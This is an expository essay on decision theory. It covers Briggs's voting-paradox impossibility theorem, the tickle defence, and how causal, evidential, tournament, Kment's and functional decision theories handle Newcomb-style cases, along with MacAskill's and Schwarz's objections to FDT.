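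A defender of CDT might say that third selves should sometimes count. In the three-option table, an agent who is half sure that she will choose C has some reason to think the predictor foresaw C, which is a reason to prefer B to A. *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* takes a similar view of the principle that adding an option should never reverse the ranking of the others. It accepts that new options may sometimes affect the ranking, and objects to BT only for letting them do so in cases where they clearly shouldn't. By that standard, the Babylon case doesn't show that self-sovereignty holds without exception.

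The demand for a single score is open to question. Sobel (2022), in *Cyclical Preferences and World Bayesianism*, distinguishes preferences revealed by hypothetical choices between two options from an agent's actual valuations of her options. He argues that a rational agent's pairwise preferences can be cyclical but her valuations cannot. The agent in the table might choose A if only A and B were available, B if only B and C were, and C if only C and A were. She has difficulty only if she tries to combine these choices into one ranking of all three options. Theories that compare options in pairs make use of this distinction.

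According to List, most social choice theorists now study the trade-offs among voting procedures and no longer read Arrow's theorem as purely negative. Briggs's theorem can likewise be a reason to study the trade-offs among decision theories. It shows that every decision theory must violate at least one of its conditions, but a theory that violates a condition only in strange cases may still be better than one that violates it often.

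### The tickle defence

The impossibility theorem depends on disagreement among voters, so it matters less if they rarely disagree. In *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes*, Briggs uses the tickle defence to show that they agree in most decisions.

Suppose first that choosing an option is no evidence about the states, so that Cr(K given A) = Cr(K) for every option and state. Every self then has the agent's present credences. The value that the A-self puts on an option B is

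V_A(B) = Σ Cr(K given A) × V(B and K) = Σ Cr(K) × V(B and K) = CDT(B)

The same holds for all the other selves, so the rows of the profile are identical. EDT's score for B is the value the B-self assigns to it, which is now CDT(B). BT's score is CDT(B) minus the average value of the options, which is the same for every option. All three theories therefore rank the options the same way, and none of them can violate the Pareto condition.

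CDT and EDT are guaranteed to coincide if the selves have the same credences. Agreement on a ranking is not enough, because in Newcomb's problem the selves agree but EDT recommends the option they both reject. According to the tickle defence, the selves do have the same credences, since an agent who knows her own motives gains no further evidence about the states from her act.

The name comes from an example in which the agent feels a tickle in her little finger exactly when the predictor has filled the opaque box. If she feels the tickle, she already knows the money is there, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it. Ellery Eells argued that knowledge of one's own beliefs and desires can have the same effect. Khan (2023) sets out Eells's argument in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, using a version of the smoking case in which a gene causes both lung cancer and a liking for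 cigarettes.

Let G be the proposition that the agent has the gene, let S be the proposition that she smokes, and let T be a full description of her beliefs and desires. Eells assumes that the gene can affect her choice only through what she believes and wants. Once T is given, then, the gene makes no difference to how likely she is to smoke:

Cr(S given T and G) = Cr(S given T and not-G)

If she knows her own mind, she is certain of T, so we can drop it:

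Cr(S given G) = Cr(S given not-G)

Probabilistic independence works in both directions. If having the gene is no evidence that she will smoke, smoking is no evidence that she has the gene:

Cr(G given S) = Cr(G given not-S)

Since smoking was evidence of cancer only because it was evidence of the gene, it is no longer evidence of cancer. EDT now recommends that she smoke, as CDT does.

This is plausible for many medical correlations, but the argument works only if she knows her desires well and the gene doesn't affect how she reasons from them to a choice. Eells assumed that whatever made her rational, such as her training, would affect her reasoning far more than the gene would.

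Reliable predictors are harder to accommodate. Khan notes that Eells's reasoning leads to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. That works if the predictor relies only on the agent's beliefs and desires, because the agent already has all the evidence the predictor used. But a one-boxer and a two-boxer may believe the same things about the boxes and want money equally, differing only in their decision rule. A predictor who can detect the rule knows something that T leaves out. If the predictor is right 99% of the time even among people who share all the agent's beliefs and desires, her choice is still strong evidence about the box.

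The difficulty is plainer with a perfect predictor. Whatever the agent knows about herself, she will be certain after choosing A that the predictor foresaw A. Her choice gives her no new evidence about the prediction only if she was already certain of this, in which case she was also certain that she would choose A. Adding her decision rule to T might make her certain, but then she would have nothing left to deliberate about. The tickle defence therefore doesn't remove the circle in the three-option table as long as the agent is unsure what she will do.

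Simon Huttegger has proposed a version in which the agent doesn't need full self-knowledge at the start, and her act and the state become independent in her credences as she deliberates. He builds on a model by Brian Skyrms in which an agent becomes more confident that she will choose whichever option currently looks better, then updates her credences about the states accordingly. According to Khan, Huttegger's version leads EDT to two-boxing regardless of the details of the process. This makes sense, because once the act and the state are independent, two-boxing scores higher whatever the agent's credence that the box is full.

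Death in Damascus has no such dominant option. In Khan's version, Tereza is in Damascus and can stay or flee to Aleppo. Surviving is worth 10 to her, and fleeing lowers her payoff by 1. Suppose deliberation has made her act independent of Death's location, and let q be her final credence that Death will be in Aleppo. Staying is then worth 10q and fleeing is worth 9 − 10q, so she should stay if q is above 0.45 and flee if it is below.

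Her two future selves now agree, but what they agree on depends on the value of q after deliberation. Khan proves that in this problem, unlike in Newcomb's, the answer can depend on exactly how the tickle operates, and concludes that reconciling EDT with CDT here requires more questionable assumptions.

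## What the result means for causal, evidential and functional decision theory

Since every rule that scores options violates either the Pareto condition or self-sovereignty in some case, a single counterexample no longer refutes a theory. A causal decision theorist can show that EDT violates the Pareto condition in the smoking lesion case, but an evidential decision theorist can answer that CDT violates self-sovereignty in the psychopath button case. Each has to say which condition she gives up and why. Verdicts on cases still count, because some violations are much harder to accept than others.

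Podgorski and Kment both mention Briggs, but only Podgorski responds to the theorem. Podgorski's *Tournament Decision Theory* credits Briggs with the picture of options as both voters and candidates, and builds a theory that does not rely on a single score. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* cites only Briggs's objection to benchmark theory, and rejects Wedgwood's verdict on the case in that objection.

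### Defending causal decision theory

James Joyce's 2012 version of CDT, in which the agent deliberates until her credences settle, makes the weights that CDT gives to her future selves less arbitrary. Paul ends up with a 10% credence that he will press the psychopath button whether he starts at 1% or 20%, so his starting credence no longer affects what he should do.

With three options, Joyce's version still violates self-sovereignty. In the table used to prove Briggs's theorem, the agent's credences settle only when she gives each option a credence of 1/3, and all three options then score 2. If the C-self instead values A, B and C at 3, 2 and 1, the agent settles on a credence of 2/3 in A and 1/3 in C. A then scores 7/3 and B scores 4/3, so they are no longer tied, even though neither the A-self nor the B-self has changed.

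*Tournament Decision Theory* also objects that a settled credence isn't a choice. In Asymmetric Death in Damascus, Joyce's agent ends up 55% confident that she will stay in Aleppo. This doesn't mean she should toss a weighted coin, since she may have no way of randomizing, or randomizing may carry a penalty. Joyce can answer with David Velleman's view that a decision is a kind of self-fulfilling belief about what one will do, but then Joyce's defence of CDT depends on a disputed theory of what decisions are.

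Arif Ahmed's case Dicing with Death is harder to answer. Death has again predicted which of two cities you will be in. Surviving is worth 1,000 and dying is worth 0 in either city. For a fee of 1, you can let a coin choose the city, and Death can't predict the coin. Paying is worth 499, while choosing for yourself means almost certain death. Yet CDT never recommends paying. If your credence that Death is in Aleppo is p, going to Damascus is worth 1,000p and staying in Aleppo is worth 1,000(1 − p), and one of these is always at least 500. Joyce's version doesn't recommend paying either, because at the settled credence of 50% both cities are worth 500.

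### Defending evidential decision theory

EDT's defenders can justify violating the Pareto condition by pointing out that one-boxers end up richer than two-boxers. Perhaps people shouldn't follow their future selves' unanimous advice if doing so leaves them poorer.

Two-boxers answer that the one-boxers were offered more money in the first place. *When to take one box, when to take two* supports this with a prisoner's dilemma between two embezzlers. Each can cooperate, which leaves her partner's $1,000,000 alone, or defect and gain $1,000. If the embezzlers are paired at random, cooperators end up $1,000 poorer on average than defectors. Cooperators can end up richer if some groups are more cooperative than others and both partners always come from the same group. But this is because cooperators tend to belong to cooperative groups, and nobody can change her group by cooperating.

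This shows that a group's average wealth can be a poor guide to what its members should do. One-boxers may still think that a predictor who has examined them individually differs from a partner who just happens to belong to the same group.

Ahmed defends EDT by turning the two-boxers' complaint against CDT. Whatever the predictor did, a one-boxer could have had $1,000 more, which is why both future selves prefer two-boxing. Ahmed argues that CDT's followers are open to the same complaint in a two-stage problem called Newcomb insurance. The opaque box now holds $100 if the predictor foresaw one-boxing and nothing otherwise, and the transparent box is empty. After choosing, but before opening the box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and betting "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25. The totals are:

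| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet "right" | 125 | −75 |
| Take one, bet "wrong" | 75 | 75 |
| Take two, bet "right" | 25 | 25 |
| Take two, bet "wrong" | 175 | −25 |

If the predictor is more than 75% reliable, CDT recommends betting "right" at the second stage, whatever the agent did at the first, so she ends up in the first or third row. The fourth row always pays $50 more than the first, and the second always pays $50 more than the third. By following CDT at each stage, she therefore carries out a plan that is worse in every state than another available plan. Ahmed accepts that EDT's followers face the same complaint, but he argues that it can't favour CDT.

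*When to take one box, when to take two* replies that setting up this problem would require a fantastical device, such as a highly accurate simulation of the agent's thoughts, and that with such a device CDT and EDT both reach a sensible decision. This limits how often the problem could arise, but the theoretical difficulty remains, because a rule can satisfy the Pareto condition in every single decision and still violate it over a series of them.

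### Comparing options in pairs

*Tournament Decision Theory* tries to keep two-boxing without CDT's problems by comparing options two at a time instead of giving each a single score. To compare A with B, we add the amount by which the A-self prefers A to B to the amount by which the B-self does. Either amount can be negative, and A wins if the total is positive. No other self has a vote, and the agent's credences about what she will choose don't affect the result.

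In Newcomb's problem, both selves prefer two-boxing, so it wins. In Asymmetric Death in Damascus, the Aleppo-self prefers Damascus by 900 and the Damascus-self prefers Aleppo by 1,100, so Aleppo wins. In Dicing with Death, choosing the coin beats choosing either city.

The theory also departs from EDT in some problems where no option dominates. Suppose that if the predictor foresaw A, it put $10,000 in box A and left box B empty. If it foresaw B, it paid $1,000,000 into the agent's bank account yesterday, put $1,000 in box B and left box A empty. EDT recommends B because choosing B is evidence that the agent already has the $1,000,000. The pairwise comparison favours A, since the A-self is $10,000 better off than if she had chosen B, while the B-self is only $1,000 better off than if she had chosen A.

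With more than two options, pairwise comparisons can form a cycle. In Briggs's three-option table, for example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Podgorski provisionally uses a rule from voting theory called the top cycle, which permits every option in the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it, so here the agent may choose any of the three. Under this rule, adding an option that isn't itself permissible never changes which of the others are permissible, so an impermissible trip to Babylon can't affect the choice between Aleppo and Damascus.

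But the theory has to permit some unattractive choices. Suppose the A-self values A, B and C at 2, 1 and 5, and the other two selves both value them at 3, 2 and 1. A still beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so B is permissible even though every self prefers A to B. Podgorski accepts a similar result in a case called Three Crates, and argues that the agent can reasonably be untroubled by it because each option loses to another. He also points out that his theory never requires a dominated option, and permits one only when the option that dominates it is also permissible. This is a much milder fault than benchmark theory's, which can require a dominated option. But giving up the single score doesn't fully preserve the Pareto condition.

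### Kment's combination of the two theories

Another of Ahmed's cases makes the Pareto condition look doubtful. As Kment presents it, you are certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything you do. You can raise your arm or leave it down, and each act is a bet on P, the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the laws together guarantee that you leave it down.

| | P is true | P is false |
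|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | +10 | −1 |
| Leave it down | +1 | −10 |

Raising your arm pays $9 more whether P is true or false, and you can't affect the past or the laws, so CDT recommends it. But if you raise your arm, P is false and you lose $1. If you leave it down, P is true and you win $1. Ahmed and Kment both think you should leave it down. Yet both your future selves would prefer raising it, just as both prefer two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, so siding with them here means choosing a certain loss over a certain gain.

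Fusco (2023) defends CDT against a related challenge from Elga, and stresses the role of laws of nature as predictors. If the laws are like the predictor in Newcomb's problem, raising your arm is like taking both boxes, and a two-boxer might accept losing the dollar as she accepts finding the box empty.

Kment responds by combining the two theories. He proposes assessing each option on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts your decision doesn't affect. This gives the same scores as EDT if you are certain that those facts already determine your act, and the same scores as CDT if you are certain that they don't. If you are unsure, an option's score is a weighted average of the two. Under this proposal, you should leave your arm down in Ahmed's case, take one box if you are certain that your choice in Newcomb's problem is predetermined, and take both if you are certain it isn't.

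The advice can therefore change suddenly. Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable and you initially think the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty. If you are certain that the past makes one of the acts 99.99% likely without determining it, one-boxing scores 500,000 and two-boxing 501,000. If you become certain that the past determines your act, the scores change to 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing. Kment replies that the jump follows from assessing each option on the assumption that it is possible. If your act is predetermined, assuming that one-boxing is possible means assuming that you will one-box, which is strong evidence that the box is full. This explains the jump, but someone who finds the jump incredible could treat it as a reason to reject this way of assessing options.

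Kment's theory violates Briggs's Pareto condition when it recommends one-boxing. It also violates Briggs's other condition, self-sovereignty, because its advice changes with your view of determinism even if both future selves value the options as before.

### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion case. Neither EDT nor CDT allows this combination in the standard versions of the two cases. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe a decision procedure as a mathematical function that takes beliefs and goals and returns an act. The agent should ask which output of this function would have the best results, counting its effects everywhere that something computes or models the function.

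Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work properly and add 6,288 to 1,048, both display 7,336, although neither affects the other. They call this relation "subjunctive dependence". The prediction subjunctively depends on the agent's decision procedure because the predictor has an accurate model of it. A lesion doesn't model anything, so its correlation with smoking is merely statistical.

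In the earlier notation, the score is roughly:

FDT(A) = Σ Cr(K if the agent's procedure were to output A) × V(A and K)

These credences are the same as EDT's in Newcomb's problem and the same as CDT's in the smoking lesion.

Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction with an argument about binding promises. Before the prediction, a follower of CDT would bind herself to take one box, because this would cause the predictor to expect it. She wouldn't bind herself not to smoke, because this wouldn't protect her from the lesion. So the cases do seem to differ, although a two-boxer can say that the difference matters only before the boxes are filled.

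Briggs's theorem applies to FDT too, because the proof covers any rule that scores options, however it computes the scores. In Newcomb's problem, both future selves prefer taking two boxes but FDT recommends taking one, so it violates the Pareto condition, as EDT does. It also violates self-sovereignty. Suppose a lesion, rather than a predictor, determines whether the opaque box is empty and whether people tend to take both boxes. If the probabilities are unchanged, each self values the options as in Newcomb's problem, but FDT now recommends taking both. Its recommendation changes even though the votes don't, so FDT isn't a voting rule over future selves.

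A functional decision theorist could reply that these conditions assume a causal view of what counts as a state. If she doesn't count the prediction as a state, because it depends on her decision procedure, she can say that both selves ought to prefer one-boxing. FDT then looks like CDT with a broader idea of dependence, but it shares CDT's difficulties wherever a correlation is merely statistical. FDT gives Paul the same advice about the button as CDT, unless being a psychopath depends partly on which decision procedure one follows.

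Functional decision theory has several forerunners, including Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (2009) and Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (2010). In a 2011 LessWrong discussion of *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes*, one reader complained that Briggs mentioned neither, and that such problems become trivial when restated in a programming language. Another replied that the voting idea was new and that the argument was precise enough in English. Briggs's theorem also covers those two theories if they score options.

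### Which agents do better?

Yudkowsky and Soares judge a theory by how much utility its followers would get on average if they faced a problem repeatedly. By this standard, the best agent takes one box and smokes. Causal decision theorists reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, and that one could also invent a predictor who rewards people for choosing whichever act comes first alphabetically. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that such a predictor rewards a way of deciding, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to the act it expects, and anyone can take one box.

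Whether followers of causal decision theory (CDT) or functional decision theory (FDT) do better depends on which people we compare. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a published referee report, Wolfgang Schwarz imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. FDT recommends refusing, because people who predictably refuse are seldom blackmailed. Among people who are already being blackmailed, CDT's followers, who pay, do far better. If we also count how often each kind of person is blackmailed, FDT's followers may do better. Schwarz adds that CDT's followers can get many of the same benefits by having different desires, such as enough pride to prefer ruin to submission.

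He also describes a case in which FDT's followers do worse over a whole lifetime. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he thinks his father followed FDT and faced the same choice. If following FDT meant not having children, he would probably never have existed, and he would rather exist miserably than not exist. If he follows FDT, he will therefore have children and live a worse life than a follower of CDT would.

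Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors often rank decision theories without defining good performance. He proposes imagining that someone imposes a theory on a whole population, for instance through education, and measuring how its members fare. In Newcomb's problem, the result would depend on when this happened. People would gain if they learned to take one box before the predictor examined them, but would each lose $1,000 if they learned it after the boxes were filled. One-boxers and two-boxers could agree on both results and still disagree about which one shows what is rational.

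### MacAskill's objections

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) presents a case, Bomb, in which FDT's advice seems much worse than one-boxing. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it, and Right is empty but costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in Left because she predicted that you would take Right. She left a note explaining this. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect anyone's later predictions.

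FDT recommends Left because, if your procedure had output "Left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and not placed the bomb, and you would have saved $100. CDT and EDT both recommend Right. FDT violates a principle MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain what each option will bring should choose the best one. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must satisfy this principle. Both future selves know about the bomb and prefer Right, so FDT also violates the Pareto condition in a case where EDT satisfies it.

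FDT's defenders can appeal to average utility. Someone disposed to take Left almost never finds a bomb there, and saves $100 each time she doesn't. On average she does better than someone disposed to take Right, unless burning to death is worse than losing $10^26. But this is a reason to want the disposition before the prediction is made. By the time she reads the note, she knows she is in the exceptional case, and it's hard to see why the average should still matter.

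Supporters of FDT and CDT may be asking different questions. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* traces the dispute partly to this, and quotes Paul Christiano's view that people disagree about what the project of decision theory is. If FDT is a theory of which commitments to make, it needn't conflict with CDT's advice about what to do once the boxes are filled. But in a discussion of *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, one reader asks why an agent should be able to bind herself by "decid[ing] to follow FDT" when she can't do so in other ways. A follower of CDT would also bind herself if she could do it in time.

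MacAskill's other main objection is that there may be no fact about which procedure a predictor is running. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. It may be computing the negative of each sum, or the same sums as ours with the minus sign meaning "positive". MacAskill thinks the answer depends on how we interpret the display. If so, whether the predictor ran your procedure also depends on interpretation, and so does FDT's advice. FDT's defenders would need an account of when two physical processes carry out the same computation. They would also need to explain how to suppose that a function has an output it can't have. This is hard because, as Schwarz points out, anything follows from a falsehood in ordinary mathematics, and Yudkowsky and Soares leave it as an open problem.

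Even with such an account, FDT might rarely recommend one-boxing. A predictor could base its predictions on nationality, because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, without modelling anyone's reasoning. MacAskill argues that FDT would then most naturally recommend taking two boxes, although the usual case for one-boxing doesn't depend on how the predictor works. A defender of FDT could accept this advice, but would lose much of the original motivation for the theory.

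*When to take one box, when to take two* argues that the only predictors we could actually build would use statistical patterns like these, and that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts. The simulation might be conscious, so the agent couldn't tell whether she was the simulation or the original. If she were the simulation, her choice would cause the box to be filled or left empty, so CDT would recommend one-boxing. If this is right, CDT and FDT agree about Newcomb's problem for both kinds of predictor.

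According to the original blog post of *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, no more than a handful of academic decision theorists accept FDT. Some of its supporters consider it unfinished. In a discussion of *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct*, one commenter believes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares developed the theory, sees it as one formal version of a broader approach, with known faults. The commenter thinks it would probably be dangerous to instruct the AI model Claude to follow FDT exactly.
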